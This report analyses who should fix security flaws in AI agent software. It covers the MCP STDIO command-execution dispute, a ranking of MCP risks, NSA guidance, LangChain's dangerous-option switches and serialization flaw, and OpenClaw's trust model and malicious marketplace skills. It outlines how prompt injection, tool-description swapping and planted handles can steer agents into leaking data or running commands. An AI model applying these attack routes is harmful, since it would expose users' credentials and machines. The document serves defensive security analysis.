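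One proposal would have marketplace registries require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had checked. This would make malicious entries easier to trace and remove, though a signature does not prove that the code is safe. Because the registries would do most of the work, the proposal is weak evidence that the software development kits are at fault.

### The argument for leaving the kits alone

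Ben Hirschberg, co-founder of the security company ARMO, published the fullest reply a week after OX's announcement. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, accepts that the vulnerabilities are real but denies that they reveal a flaw in MCP. His argument, together with the maintainers' answers, runs as follows:

1. The STDIO transport exists to start the program that a configuration names.
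2. Many ordinary developer tools do the same, and nobody treats that as a vulnerability.
3. The danger arises when an application lets untrusted input reach the configuration.
4. The application's developer controls that path, and the maintainer of the kit does not.
5. The fault, and the duty to repair it, therefore lie with the application.

Hirschberg's closest comparison is Jupyter, which scientists use to write and run code in notebooks. Jupyter reads a command from a file and runs it to start the component that executes the notebook's code. A development container, which gives programmers a ready-made working environment, can include a command that runs on their own machine when they open the project. Hirschberg finds no separate approval step for that command, so he considers it more exposed than MCP.

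He also compares the dispute to a 2024 vulnerability in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Git runs small scripts called hooks by design, but the vulnerability let a specially prepared project add its own hook while a user was copying the project. Git's developers had to prevent this without having to remove hooks altogether. By the same reasoning, LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, should stop strangers from entering commands, and MCP can keep running them.

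This explains well where the individual bugs are, but it is less convincing as a reason for the maintainers to do nothing. A design can be common in other tools without being safe, and Hirschberg himself gives some of the evidence against this one. He describes a worm that spread through more than 795 packages by using installation commands in npm, the main package system for JavaScript. He also praises direnv, a tool that asks for approval again whenever its configuration file changes, and says MCP could adopt something similar.

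His ranking of approval steps also has a gap. He places MCP in the middle because Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each server, but those prompts belong to the two applications. An integrator who builds a web service on the kit alone has no approval prompt unless they write one, and OX took control of products of that kind.

Hirschberg concedes that agents have changed the problem. The makers of older tools assumed that a person would review a configuration file before anything ran it, but a malicious web page can now lead an agent to write the file. He concludes that the whole ecosystem needs stronger approval steps and that Anthropic has no special duty to provide them. But Anthropic maintained the kits for a protocol designed for agents, so it had more reason than the makers of Jupyter to expect configurations that no person had read.

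### Consent before a one-click installation

The MCP project had already dealt with one version of the danger by putting a duty on the makers of client applications. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a rule for applications that install a local server with one click. The project adopted the proposal, known as SEP-1024, and its official guidance now contains the rule. Before running anything, such an application MUST show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous, and wait for the user's explicit approval. It SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox, a stronger protection that is only recommended.

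SEP-1024 shows that the project understood at least five months before OX's first contact that a hostile command could take over a user's machine. The project required a safeguard and assigned it to the party that controls the user interface. That is sensible for a desktop assistant, since a software kit cannot display a dialog in an application it has no information about.

The rule offers much less protection for a web service. A stranger who enters the command on the contractor's settings page would also be the one to click "approve", while the contractor, whose machine is at risk, sees nothing. Only a login, a fixed list of servers or a sandbox would help in that case. Delimarsky also acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning, that attackers can disguise a command, and that some applications will implement the rule badly.

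OX Security's work on coding assistants shows that whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can depend on a single click. Windsurf, an AI code editor, received a vulnerability identifier because a malicious page could change its configuration without any action by the user. Several similar assistants asked for at least one approval, so under their makers' standards they had no vulnerability. Yet OX Security found that users could give that approval without knowing what the change contained. Such an approval would not satisfy SEP-1024's requirement that users see the exact command.

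### Which party could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The cheapest-cost-avoider test, which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is one way to compare the two positions. It identifies the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest total cost, counting the precautions and the damage that still occurs, regardless of whose code contains the mistake.

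The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 integrators use the STDIO transport and 500 of them let outsiders influence the command. Each of those 500 will cause an average of $20,000 in damage unless someone protects its product.

If the maintainers leave the matter to the integrators, all 10,000 have to check whether they are exposed, at $100 each, which comes to $1 million. If half of the 500 exposed integrators then repair their products at $2,000 each, that adds $0.5 million. The other 250 cause $5 million of damage, for a total of $6.5 million.

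Alternatively, the maintainers could spend $0.3 million on a kit that starts only commands the developer has listed in advance. Suppose this prevents 90% of the $10 million in possible damage, leaving $1 million, but also breaks some harmless programs, which integrators must rewrite at $1,000 each. The total cost, including the remaining damage, is $2.3 million if 1,000 programs break and $9.3 million if 8,000 do.

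A "dangerous mode" switch distributes the costs differently. Suppose the maintainers again spend $0.3 million, and every integrator spends $100 deciding whether to set the switch and editing the code. Integrators who find that they are exposed can still repair their products for $2,000.

| Choice | Precautions and rewriting | Remaining damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrators protect themselves, and half of the exposed ones do so | $1.5m | $5.0m | $6.5m |
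| Restricted kit breaks 1,000 programs | $1.3m | $1.0m | $2.3m |
| Restricted kit breaks 8,000 programs | $8.3m | $1.0m | $9.3m |
| Switch changes nobody's behaviour | $1.8m | $5.0m | $6.8m |
| Switch reduces the unprotected integrators from 250 to 100 | $2.1m | $2.0m | $4.1m |

With these numbers, the restricted kit is cheaper as long as it breaks fewer than 5,200 programs. The choice between the first two policies therefore depends on the cost of broken compatibility, which neither OX's announcement nor Hirschberg's reply estimates. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggested a fix would be hard to make without breaking functionality, but he gave no figure.

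Integrators' diligence also matters. If all 500 exposed integrators repaired their products, leaving the kit unchanged would cost only $2 million, slightly less than the lowest cost with the restricted kit. The value of the switch depends almost entirely on whether it makes developers stop and think, which experiments would have to test.

The maintainers can also influence how many existing programs a safer default would break, which is the decisive number. AWS avoided most of the disruption by applying its new default only to new buckets. The maintainers of MCP could similarly add a launch function that accepts only listed commands, teach it in their documentation, and keep the old function working under a name that signals the danger. Existing programs would stay as exposed as before, but few would break. The burden would be small on any plausible estimate, which is the strongest reason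 to think that the maintainers should have done more than revise their guidance. An integrator who puts a command box on a public page without a login would still be responsible for that choice.

### Developments since April 2026

Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that MCP's largest revision since its launch came out on 28 July 2026, and that all four of the main official kits supported it within a day. The main changes were to remote connections, authorisation and user interfaces. Kale, who builds agent systems, argues that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and their systems, which is the opposite of what OX had asked for. The revision also introduced a 12-month deprecation policy, which would make restricting STDIO less disruptive because integrators could rewrite their programs before the old behaviour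 disappeared.

The official security guidance, which now describes the revised protocol, still recommends, but does not require, that client makers sandbox local servers. But by November 2026 the Model Context Protocol community had a Security Interest Group whose remit includes the isolation of STDIO processes, ways for clients to verify the programs they start, and security defaults across the official kits.

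Repairs to individual products have been uneven. OX reported LangFlow's flaw on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement only on 18 March. OX had found that LangFlow gave a working session to visitors who had not logged in. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, recounts that IBM disclosed on 28 October that earlier fixes had left that path open. Automatic login was LangFlow's own default, so a safer MCP kit would not have removed it but could have limited what an intruder did next. In November the firm Alt Security told Newsweek that it had privately reported dozens of flaws in software built on MCP and that many still had no fix, according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. Some of those flaws may not involve STDIO, but they suggest that a policy of leaving repairs to integrators should allow for many who make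 them late or not at all.

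## Which protocol risks an integrator can and cannot fix

In the STDIO dispute, maintainers and integrators could each have reduced the danger. For other MCP risks, some parties have no effective safeguard. A server's developer, for example, can make the server refuse an expired password but cannot stop a language model from following a malicious instruction in an email. In *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026), Krakauer and Schaad try to separate the risks that a server's developer can treat from those that others must handle.

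Krakauer and Schaad start from a list of ten MCP risks by OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The list is still in beta. For each risk, they name the tier where a safeguard would work best. The server tier is the server's own code. The gateway tier is the infrastructure between servers, such as a checkpoint through which an organisation routes its agents' traffic. The protocol tier is for risks that, in their view, only a change to the MCP specification could remove.

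### Four questions about a safeguard

Krakauer and Schaad also rate how much a developer can trust a safeguard that a competent programmer has built. They ask four questions in order:

1. Can a developer write a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of code) to prove that the safeguard works? If not, go to question 3.
2. Can an attacker bypass it without exploiting a programming bug? If not, confidence is high.
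3. Does it work predictably against threats that pass through the server, but fail against threats from outside the server's reach? If so, confidence is medium.
4. Can an attacker get around it with encoding, new phrasing or the model's unpredictability? If so, confidence is low.

The fourth question does no sorting, because a "no" at that point means that the analyst has made a mistake and should start again.

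Token handling gets a high rating. A token is a string that works as a temporary pass to an account. The developer of the property firm's mailbox server can write a test that presents an expired token and checks that the server refuses it. An attacker with an expired token would need a bug to get past that check. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires a server to reject tokens meant for other services and forbids it to pass a client's token on to another service. Both rules are just as easy to test. But OWASP's entry also covers secrets left in a model's memory or in logs. An attacker can extract these through prompt injection, and a stolen token that is still valid passes the expiry check.

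Tampered dependencies get a medium rating. Most servers rely on packages by other developers, and a server's build process can compare each package's checksum, a short fingerprint of its contents, with a recorded value. A test can prove that the comparison works, but in Krakauer and Schaad's terms, the developer can verify only integrity, not safety. If an attacker corrupts a package before its maintainer publishes it, the recorded checksum is that of the corrupted version, and the package passes even though the check has no bug.

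Subverted intent, where text changes what the agent sets out to do, gets a low rating. The mailbox server can remove known attack phrases from the emails it returns, and a test can confirm that they are gone. But an attacker can reword the instruction or disguise its characters, and Krakauer and Schaad cite experiments in which such tricks defeated commercial-style filters. The filter is also not reliable in any area, because the hostile email comes through the server itself.

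### How the ten risks divide

| Risk | What goes wrong | Tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mismanagement | Passwords and tokens leak or stay valid too long | Server | High |
| Scope creep | The agent's permissions grow beyond what it needs | Server | High |
| Weak authentication and authorisation | Nobody properly checks who is calling or what they may do | Server | High |
| Tampered dependencies | A package that the server relies on contains hostile code | Server | Medium |
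| Command injection | Untrusted text ends up in a command that the agent runs | Server | Medium |
| Missing audit records | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did | Gateway | Medium |
| Shadow servers | Staff run MCP servers that their organisation has not approved | Gateway | Medium |
| Tool poisoning | An attacker corrupts a tool or its output to steer the model | Protocol | Low |
| Subverted intent | Text that the agent reads redirects it | Protocol | Low |
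| Over-sharing | Information from one task or user reaches another | Protocol | Low |

Of the ten risks, five belong to the server, two to the gateway and three to the protocol. Three are rated high, four medium and three low. OWASP's project page lists subverted intent as "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads".

Every high rating is in the server tier and every low one is in the protocol tier, but the medium ratings are split between server and gateway in a way the four questions cannot explain. Krakauer and Schaad split them by the direction of the threat. They assign corrupted packages and misled models to the server because these bring danger into it, and missing records and shadow servers to the gateway because these spread danger outwards across several servers. The distinction is reasonable, but it is in effect a fifth question. An analyst who used only the published four would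 know how far to trust a safeguard, but not whether the server's author or the organisation running the gateway should build it.

Krakauer and Schaad write that the questions give the same result whoever applies them, but they report no trial with separate analysts. Their extra example, an attacker who fills the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), suggests that the result depends on which safeguard the analyst picks. A limit on the rate of calls gets a high rating in the server tier, monitoring the combined output of several servers gets a medium rating in the gateway tier, and a fixed share of the window for each server gets a low rating in the protocol tier. Token handling would also score lower if the analyst started from a token leaked in the conversation. An integrator should therefore take a high rating to mean that one check is dependable, not that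 the whole risk has gone.

Microsoft compared its own agent security toolkit with the same OWASP list and marked tool poisoning as "covered" and token handling as only "partial". These ratings are nearly the reverse of Krakauer and Schaad's. Both can be right, because Microsoft records whether its toolkit has a component for each risk, while Krakauer and Schaad estimate whether such a component could be reliable.

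### The file-transfer server

Krakauer and Schaad tested the mapping on one MCP server for managed file transfer, software that companies use to exchange files under central control. A professional team had written the server under a large company's security rules. The highly rated safeguards worked as predicted. The server rejected expired tokens, and the file-transfer software set the minimum permissions before an agent logged in.

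The team also tried wrapping untrusted outside text in unique identifiers so that the model could distinguish it from instructions. This failed because nothing in MCP carries or recognises such identifiers. An attempt to keep sessions separate also failed, because text from every server ends up in the same context.

Two other results are weaker evidence for the mapping. The team decided not to hide sensitive fields because users would have lost functions they needed, which was a product decision rather than a protocol limit. The vendor also had no MCP-specific gateway controls and left them to its customers' discretion. Krakauer and Schaad treat this as confirmation that missing records and shadow servers are the customer's responsibility, but it shows only that the vendor had not built the controls. They do not report whether any customer had. If the property firm bought this product and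 had no gateway, nobody would be addressing either risk.

The study covers a single case, and one of the researchers took part in the work they were observing. The researchers acknowledge the possible bias and report failures as well as successes, but they ran no controlled experiments and do not say how many attacks succeeded. The case supports the claim that a capable team can reach a limit it cannot overcome by programming, but it cannot show how often other teams would reach the same limit.

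### Could a change to the protocol end prompt injection?

Krakauer and Schaad trace all three low ratings to the mixing of data and instructions, and conclude that only the specification can resolve it. But they also say the mixing happens in the model's reasoning. Even if MCP had carried the team's markers perfectly, the model might still have followed a hostile sentence inside them.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) accept this limit. In March 2026 they reviewed the labels that a server can attach to its tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", and wrote that these labels do not help a model resist prompt injection. A hostile server can also lie about its tools, so clients must distrust labels from untrusted servers.

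Labels can still help the host. If the mailbox tool were reliably labeled as returning text from strangers, the host could treat the rest of the task as contaminated once the agent had opened an email. It could then block messages to new addresses until an employee approved them. Ordinary code would enforce that rule, so instructions in an email could not override it. GitHub and OpenAI helped write a proposal for such labels, one of five related proposals open in March. By late November, the Model Context Protocol index listed none of the five as accepted or final.

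A protocol change alone therefore cannot end prompt injection, though it could give hosts information they now lack. Krakauer and Schaad deliberately left defences in the host out of their mapping because they were writing for server developers. That omission matters more to an integrator than any of the ratings. The property firm's contractor cannot fix the "protocol" risks at their source, but because it builds the host, it can prevent much of the damage by removing the tool that sends email or restricting it to approved addresses.

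### What the NSA says the specification leaves open

The National Security Agency (NSA) advises the American government and its defence suppliers on computer security. Its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes what the specification then in force left to implementers, the people who build clients and servers. Implementers decided whether to connect a session to a known identity, when to renew or revoke tokens, and what to record in an audit log. Many left out authentication altogether. MCP also gave clients and servers no standard way to exchange permissions based on a person's role, such as permission to read tenants' records but not delete them. The NSA concludes that security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

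A careful server author may be able to do little about an attack from another server. In one example, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious second server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description led the client to extract messages through the trusted server. The author of the WhatsApp server could not see the other server or control whether the user installed it. The host could see it, and could have saved the description the user approved and asked for approval again when it changed.

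The NSA makes nine recommendations. The right-hand column considers whether the property firm's contractor could carry them out.

| Recommendation | Could the contractor do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Choose maintained MCP projects and review their code | Could choose them, but may lack the skill for a full review |
| Put components in separate trust zones | Yes |
| Validate the parameters of each tool call | Yes, before the host sends the call |
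| Run tools in a sandbox with few rights | Yes for local servers, no for servers on someone else's machines |
| Sign messages and verify the signatures | No, because the server at the other end has to take part |
| Filter and monitor what tools return | Yes, but some attacks will get through |
| Log tool calls and look for anomalies | Yes, for what passes through the host |
| Track and patch vulnerabilities | Only when a supplier has released a patch, unless the contractor writes one |
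| Scan the network for open or unapproved servers | Only with the property firm's permission |

An integrator can follow most of the advice on the list. Signatures are harder because MCP has no standard for them, so the contractor would have to persuade every server's author to adopt the same scheme. The maintainers could define one for everybody. An integrator can follow the NSA's advice to scan tool output for forbidden keywords, but the protection is weak for the same reasons that subverted intent received a low rating.

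### What the July 2026 revision moved

Before MCP's revision of 28 July 2026, a client and a remote server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session ID for the client to repeat in later requests. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) records that the revision removed both. Every request must now contain everything the server needs to process it, so any of a company's machines can answer. The maintainers wanted to make large services easier to run.

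Some tasks still need information to be kept between calls. In their May announcement, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) told developers that the protocol "no longer manages that state for you". They recommend that the server create a handle, a string that identifies a piece of stored work, and that the model pass the handle back in later calls.

Suppose the calendar server gives the plumber's booking a handle. Kale warns that the handle is just a string in the conversation, so a prompt injection could expose it or plant a different one. If the server accepts anyone who knows the handle, an attacker can change the booking. The server has to check on every call whether this caller may use this handle. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tells implementers to make that check themselves, but in the MCP specification that advice is in a passage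 the maintainers label as non-binding.

The shift is smaller than Kale's account suggests. Before the revision, Model Context Protocol guidance already prohibited servers from using sessions for authentication and required any server with access controls to verify every request. A server that followed those rules has little new to do. However, the old guidance also required unpredictable session IDs, whereas the advice to make handles hard to guess is not binding. Akamai, which sells security services, finds that the revision ends session hijacking at the protocol level but leaves developers to build their own secure way of keeping state. That work falls mainly on server authors, and the property firm's contractor, whose agent depends on it, may be unable to check it.

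Other changes help integrators and deployers. Remote requests now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the message's contents. Servers must reject a request if the header and the message do not match. The revision also standardises the labels that let an organisation follow one call across several servers, which makes a joint audit record easier to build. However, the maintainers have begun to retire MCP's own logging feature and point developers to general-purpose tools. Clients and servers also supply their own names, which the protocol does not verify, so Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against relying on them for security decisions.

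Clients can't prevent one login attack without help from login services. In this attack, someone who runs one login service tricks a client into sending it a code that came from an honest service. Under a new rule, clients MUST compare the name of the service that issued the code with the name they expected, if the response includes a name. But login services only SHOULD include it, and a client that follows the rule gains no protection when they leave it out. The maintainers expect a later version to make clients reject responses without a name.

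Krakauer and Schaad worked from the June 2025 specification, two revisions before the current one, but their three low ratings would probably be the same today. The current revision does not separate data from instructions. It still recommends but does not require human approval of tool calls and authorisation for remote servers, and it still allows a server to change its list of tools over time.

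### Duties without the means to perform them

Assigning a duty to a party that cannot perform it does not prevent harm. If a contract made the mailbox server's developer responsible for preventing prompt injection, the developer could add a filter, but attackers would evade it, and the developer could not see the conversation or the agent's other tools. The contract might let the contractor recover some money after a theft, but it would not make the tenants' bank details safer. It could leave them more exposed if the contractor assumed that someone else had dealt with the risk and left outgoing email unrestricted.

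Maintainers and integrators can also use their inability to fix a risk as an excuse, when it often results from their own earlier choices. MCP's maintainers cannot inspect every host, so they are right that the protocol cannot enforce consent. But they also oversee the official kits, and they now require a conformance test before they finalise a change to the standard. They could publish a kit that blocks tool calls until the integrator has supplied an approval step. Similarly, the contractor cannot repair the model, but chose to give one agent access to the mailbox, the tenant database and unrestricted email.

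The principle applies more directly to who should operate a control than to who should answer for a failure or pay for it. The property firm probably could not have spotted the hidden line in the email, but it can still tell its tenants what happened and reimburse them. If it expects to pay, it also has a reason to ask the contractor for a more limited agent before anything goes wrong.

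## How LangChain and OpenClaw set the limits of their own responsibility

LangChain and OpenClaw publish rules about which security reports their maintainers will act on, and these rules show where the maintainers think their responsibility ends. LangChain's open-source libraries are parts for developers to build with. The property firm's contractor, for example, would choose a model, add tools and write the application around them. OpenClaw is a finished agent. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to WhatsApp, Slack or another messaging service, and can extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code written by other people. A LangChain developer can add safeguards before anyone uses the application, while an OpenClaw user often has to be the integrator and deployer as well.

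### Components that ran what the model wrote

Two early LangChain components ran code written by a language model. PALChain asked the model to answer a question by writing a short Python program, and then ran it. SQLDatabaseChain did the same with database queries. An outsider who could influence the question could therefore influence the code. In July 2023, flaws in both components were added to the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) records that an attacker could run any code through PALChain, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) records that an attacker could obtain sensitive information through SQLDatabaseChain.

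LangChain responded by moving the code to a separate package, `langchain_experimental`. In *remove CVEs*, co-founder Harrison Chase (2023) gave developers a week to switch and promised "Zero changes to functionality". LangChain (2023) explained that it wanted a main package fit for production and a separate one for trying risky ideas quickly.

Developers now had to install a package with "experimental" in its name before using PALChain, which probably kept some people away from it. But the component was no safer, and in October 2023 OSV's *langchain_experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via PALChain* (2023) described a way around the earlier fix that had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The move also affected how LangChain treated such reports, because under its 2024 bounty rules it would mark those about the experimental package as "interesting or waste of time" and publish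 them without payment.

### A switch called `allow_dangerous_requests`

LangChain's requests tools let an agent contact any web address the model chooses. The main danger is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to send a request the outsider could not send directly. A tenant might ask the property firm's agent to look up an address that exists only inside the contractor's network. Paige Thompson used the same kind of attack on Capital One.

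At first LangChain dealt with this danger in its documentation. Yurtsev (2024), in *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool*, then added a parameter that is off by default. A developer who leaves it out gets an error, and a developer who sets it gets the tool:

```python
RequestsGetTool(requests_wrapper=wrapper)
# ValueError: You must set allow_dangerous_requests to True to use this tool.

RequestsGetTool(requests_wrapper=wrapper, allow_dangerous_requests=True)
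# The tool is ready to use.
```

The rest of the error message explains how SSRF works and recommends sending requests through a proxy server, which can block internal addresses. LangChain's reference entry for *allow_dangerous_requests*, the same parameter on another component, describes it as a flag "to force users to acknowledge the risks".

Yurtsev doubted that the switch was necessary, because "The tools are already documented as dangerous". But the switch also reaches developers who have not read the documentation, since their program will not run until they respond. It doesn't check where a request goes, so a developer who sets it without adding a proxy is as exposed as before. Developers can also load tools by name with a broader switch, `allow_dangerous_tools`. LangChain's code then sets the narrower switch for them, so one decision enables several risky tools.

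GitLab's *CVE-2025-2828* (2025), a June advisory, gives the underlying problem the maximum score of 10 because the toolkit allowed requests to local addresses, including cloud metadata services. It lists version 0.0.28 as the fix and includes Yurtsev's change among its references. If that change is the fix, LangChain repaired the flaw by requiring developers to accept it. Kennedy (2026), a LangChain employee, told colleagues while drafting a security document that the scoring system rates a library by its worst-case use. The score of 10 therefore applies to the most exposed application someone could build with the toolkit, and many actual applications will be in less danger.

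### The flaw that changed LangChain's defaults

Programs built on LangChain often serialize messages and other objects, which means saving them as structured text that can be rebuilt later. LangChain marks its own saved objects with the key `lc`. Until December 2025, its saving functions did not neutralise that key when it appeared in ordinary data, so an attacker who got the key into the data could make LangChain load that data as one of its own objects.

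One such object is a placeholder for a secret. By default, the loading functions filled it with a value from the server's environment variables, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) lists twelve ways an application could be vulnerable. Several involve LangChain's own features, such as message history and an older method of streaming events, so the contractor could have been exposed without calling the loading functions. The most common route was through fields in the model's response, which an attacker could influence by prompt injection.

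LangChain repaired the saving functions and also changed three defaults for loading:

| Loading function | Before December 2025 | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects it rebuilds | Any from a broad range of LangChain packages | Only those on a narrower list |
| Secrets from environment variables | Loaded automatically | Not loaded unless the developer asks |
| Jinja2 templates, which can run Python code | Allowed | Blocked unless the developer removes the check |

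A developer can restore each of the old behaviours with a parameter. Each parameter is still an opt-in switch, but most applications do not need the behaviour it restores. LangChain warned that the new defaults would break some programs and said most users would not have to change anything. A contractor who installed the new version was protected without having to understand the flaw.

The repair is relevant to the STDIO dispute, in which nobody had estimated how many programs a safer default would break. LangChain found that it could restrict a widely used function with modest disruption, partly because it knew which objects most applications load. MCP's maintainers know much less about which commands integrators need to run, so they could not copy this approach exactly.

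The security company Cyata, whose researcher found the flaw, reported it on 4 December (Cyata, 2025). LangChain acknowledged it the next day and published the advisory within three weeks. Cyata counted about 98 million downloads of LangChain in the preceding month, but this figure, like MCP's, includes repeated automated installations. LangChain paid $4,000 for the report, while its earlier bounties had been at most $125. Cyata sells products for controlling agents and had reason to emphasise the danger, but it also praised LangChain for changing the permissive defaults as well as fixing the bug.

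LangChain has since used the same pattern elsewhere. According to DepScope, it deprecated some old functions that could read files from the server and will remove them in version 2.0. Until then, developers who need the unrestricted version have to set `allow_dangerous_paths`. LangChain's repairs still include warnings, and it has come to accept that a missing warning can itself be a vulnerability. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain-Classic package* includes a 2026 flaw in the kit for LangSmith, LangChain's commercial platform. The kit loaded prompts that strangers had published in the same way as a developer's own, without warning that they came from outside.

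### What LangChain leaves to developers

In early 2026, LangChain still had a rule that "Code documented with security notices" would probably fall outside its scope, although it decided each case separately. Under that rule, adding a notice to a dangerous function could be enough to make the danger the developer's responsibility.

The rules in force in December 2026 depend more on defaults. LangChain asks researchers for flaws in a project's default behaviour and in the configurations that developers commonly use. It excludes:

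- vulnerabilities in the developer's own code;
- flaws that appear only when a developer has relaxed a secure default or made some other unusual or insecure choice;
- prompt injection and unsafe model behaviour, unless an attacker uses them to exploit a flaw in the framework's code;
- functions that LangChain has deprecated, and its templates and examples;
- flaws in other people's packages, unless the reporter can show the effect through LangChain's code.

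On the first point, LangChain adds, "The framework running developer-supplied code, configuration, or integrations as designed is expected behavior." Anthropic also used the word "expected" for the STDIO transport.

The serialization flaw would qualify under these rules even though it can begin with prompt injection, because LangChain's own code treated data as an object. A tenant getting an agent to fetch an internal address probably would not, because the contractor had to set `allow_dangerous_requests` first. That setting alerts the developer and moves later harm outside the maintainer's scope. This is fairer than the older rule about notices, since the developer has at least taken a deliberate step, and a researcher can still challenge a default that is unsafe from the start.

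LangChain pays no bounties for flaws in its open-source projects under its current programme. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2026 had already excluded `langchain-community`, a package of integrations that volunteers largely maintain, from payment, and did not cover the experimental package. The current programme's page lists 190 submissions and 25 acceptances. LangChain also rejects duplicates and unchecked AI-generated reports, so the low acceptance rate is not a measure of how many researchers had found a real danger that LangChain considers the developer's responsibility.

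LangChain's staff have disagreed about where the project's responsibility ends. In March 2026 Kennedy proposed a draft threat model for Deep Agents, one of LangChain's agent kits, with a column headed "Project Responsibility Ends At". For prompt injection, responsibility ended at providing a step in which a person approves the agent's actions. A colleague asked why the draft left prompt injection out. Kennedy replied that LangChain does not restrict which models developers use and so cannot guarantee how they will behave. Another reviewer questioned whether the protection the draft described against dangerous shell commands existed in the kit or its command-line program. The exchange shows a weakness in limiting a maintainer's responsibility to supplying a safeguard, since someone still has to confirm that the safeguard exists.

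Kennedy proposed similar documents for the main LangChain packages in April. They describe a shell tool that passes the model's commands to the operating system without validating them, "by design", and leaves isolation to separate settings. Yurtsev objected to a line suggesting that developers who opted in to Jinja2 templates accepted the risk that remained in a restricted environment. Yurtsev wrote that the restriction was weak and that most users did not know this.

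LangChain's security guidance makes it part of developers' share of the responsibility to give an agent the narrowest permissions that will work, assume it may use those permissions in any way they allow, and combine several protections. For example, if a database password permits deletion, the developer should assume the model may delete something. The property firm's contractor can follow this advice because the contractor decides which accounts and tools the agent receives.

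### Whom OpenClaw trusts

OpenClaw runs through a gateway, a program that connects messaging services to the model and its tools. Its *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway serves one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who logs in to the gateway or can edit its configuration counts as a trusted operator. People who can only message the agent still share the authority of its tools. If the property firm put one OpenClaw agent in a chat with both its employees and its tenants, a tenant could try to steer it with the same permissions as an employee. OpenClaw's maintainers don't support that arrangement and tell users to run separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

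Installed plugins count as trusted code and can do anything OpenClaw itself can do. The language model is not trusted, and OpenClaw tells users to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit who can reach the agent and what the agent can do. In the maintainers' experience, most failures happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

OpenClaw's security policy became more precise about prompt injection during 2026. The version of 8 February excluded "Public Internet Exposure", uses that the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". A later, longer version from early 2026 still excluded internet exposure, but excluded prompt injection only when the attack did not get past a login, a sandbox or a rule about what the agent may do. OpenClaw's current trust model uses the same test.

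The two projects' rules compare as follows:

| Subject of the report | LangChain | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection alone | Excluded | Excluded |
| Prompt injection that leads to a further security failure | Accepted if it exploits the framework's code | Accepted if it gets past a security boundary |
| A dangerous option that someone switched on | Excluded | Excluded |
| An unsafe default | Accepted if a realistic attack works | Excluded if OpenClaw documents the default as intentional |
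| Hostile code that someone chose to install | Excluded unless the flaw shows through LangChain's code | Excluded unless it gets past a security boundary |

OpenClaw's row on defaults matters most. In the standard setup for a single trusted operator, the agent can run commands on the user's machine without asking for approval. The maintainers call this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself." Under the early-2026 policy, the sandbox was also off by default.

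OpenClaw's pages conflict on whether the agent needs approval to run commands. On its security programme's site, OpenClaw tells users that the agent refuses commands by default unless they are on an approved list or the user allows them. A user who reads only that site may expect an approval prompt, which is absent by default according to OpenClaw's trust model. The site's statement that "Nothing is out of scope" is compatible with the maintainers' list of reports they will close, because it describes which parts of OpenClaw the programme will review.

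### Exposed installations and malicious skills

The internet exposure that OpenClaw excluded from its reports was already common. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that on 25 January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. It lists access to credentials and the ability to run commands among the consequences. On 31 January, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 installations reachable from the internet. Some of these may have required a login, so the count does not mean that intruders controlled that many machines.

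OpenClaw's early-2026 policy already described local access as the default and warned that the web interface was "not hardened for public exposure". Many of the owners had therefore probably changed a setting or put the gateway behind a public server. They may have done so for an ordinary reason, such as reaching the agent while away from home. OpenClaw recommends an encrypted tunnel for this, but setting one up takes more knowledge than opening a port.

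Skills, which come mainly from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, created a different problem. In early February, the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined there, or about 12%, were malicious. Nearly all of the 341 belonged to one campaign. Many included instructions to install an extra program that the skill supposedly needed, and the program stole passwords. The figure does not measure how many people installed the malicious skills.

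In one revision of its policy, OpenClaw required reports about plugins to show that a plugin had got past a security boundary, "not only malicious behavior from a trusted-installed plugin". This requirement makes sense for the core program, which cannot distinguish a user's deliberate choice from a mistake. But OpenClaw also runs the marketplace that offers skills to users, where it can inspect a skill before anyone installs it. OX Security made the same point about registries of MCP servers.

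In February OpenClaw began checking the skills on its marketplace, ClawHub, with VirusTotal, a service that compares files against many malware scanners. This should catch known malicious programs, but a skill can also do harm through instructions in plain English, which such scanners often miss. OpenClaw's security programme lists integrity checks for skills, signed releases and approval for sensitive actions as further goals. OpenClaw appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security testing company, to lead the work.

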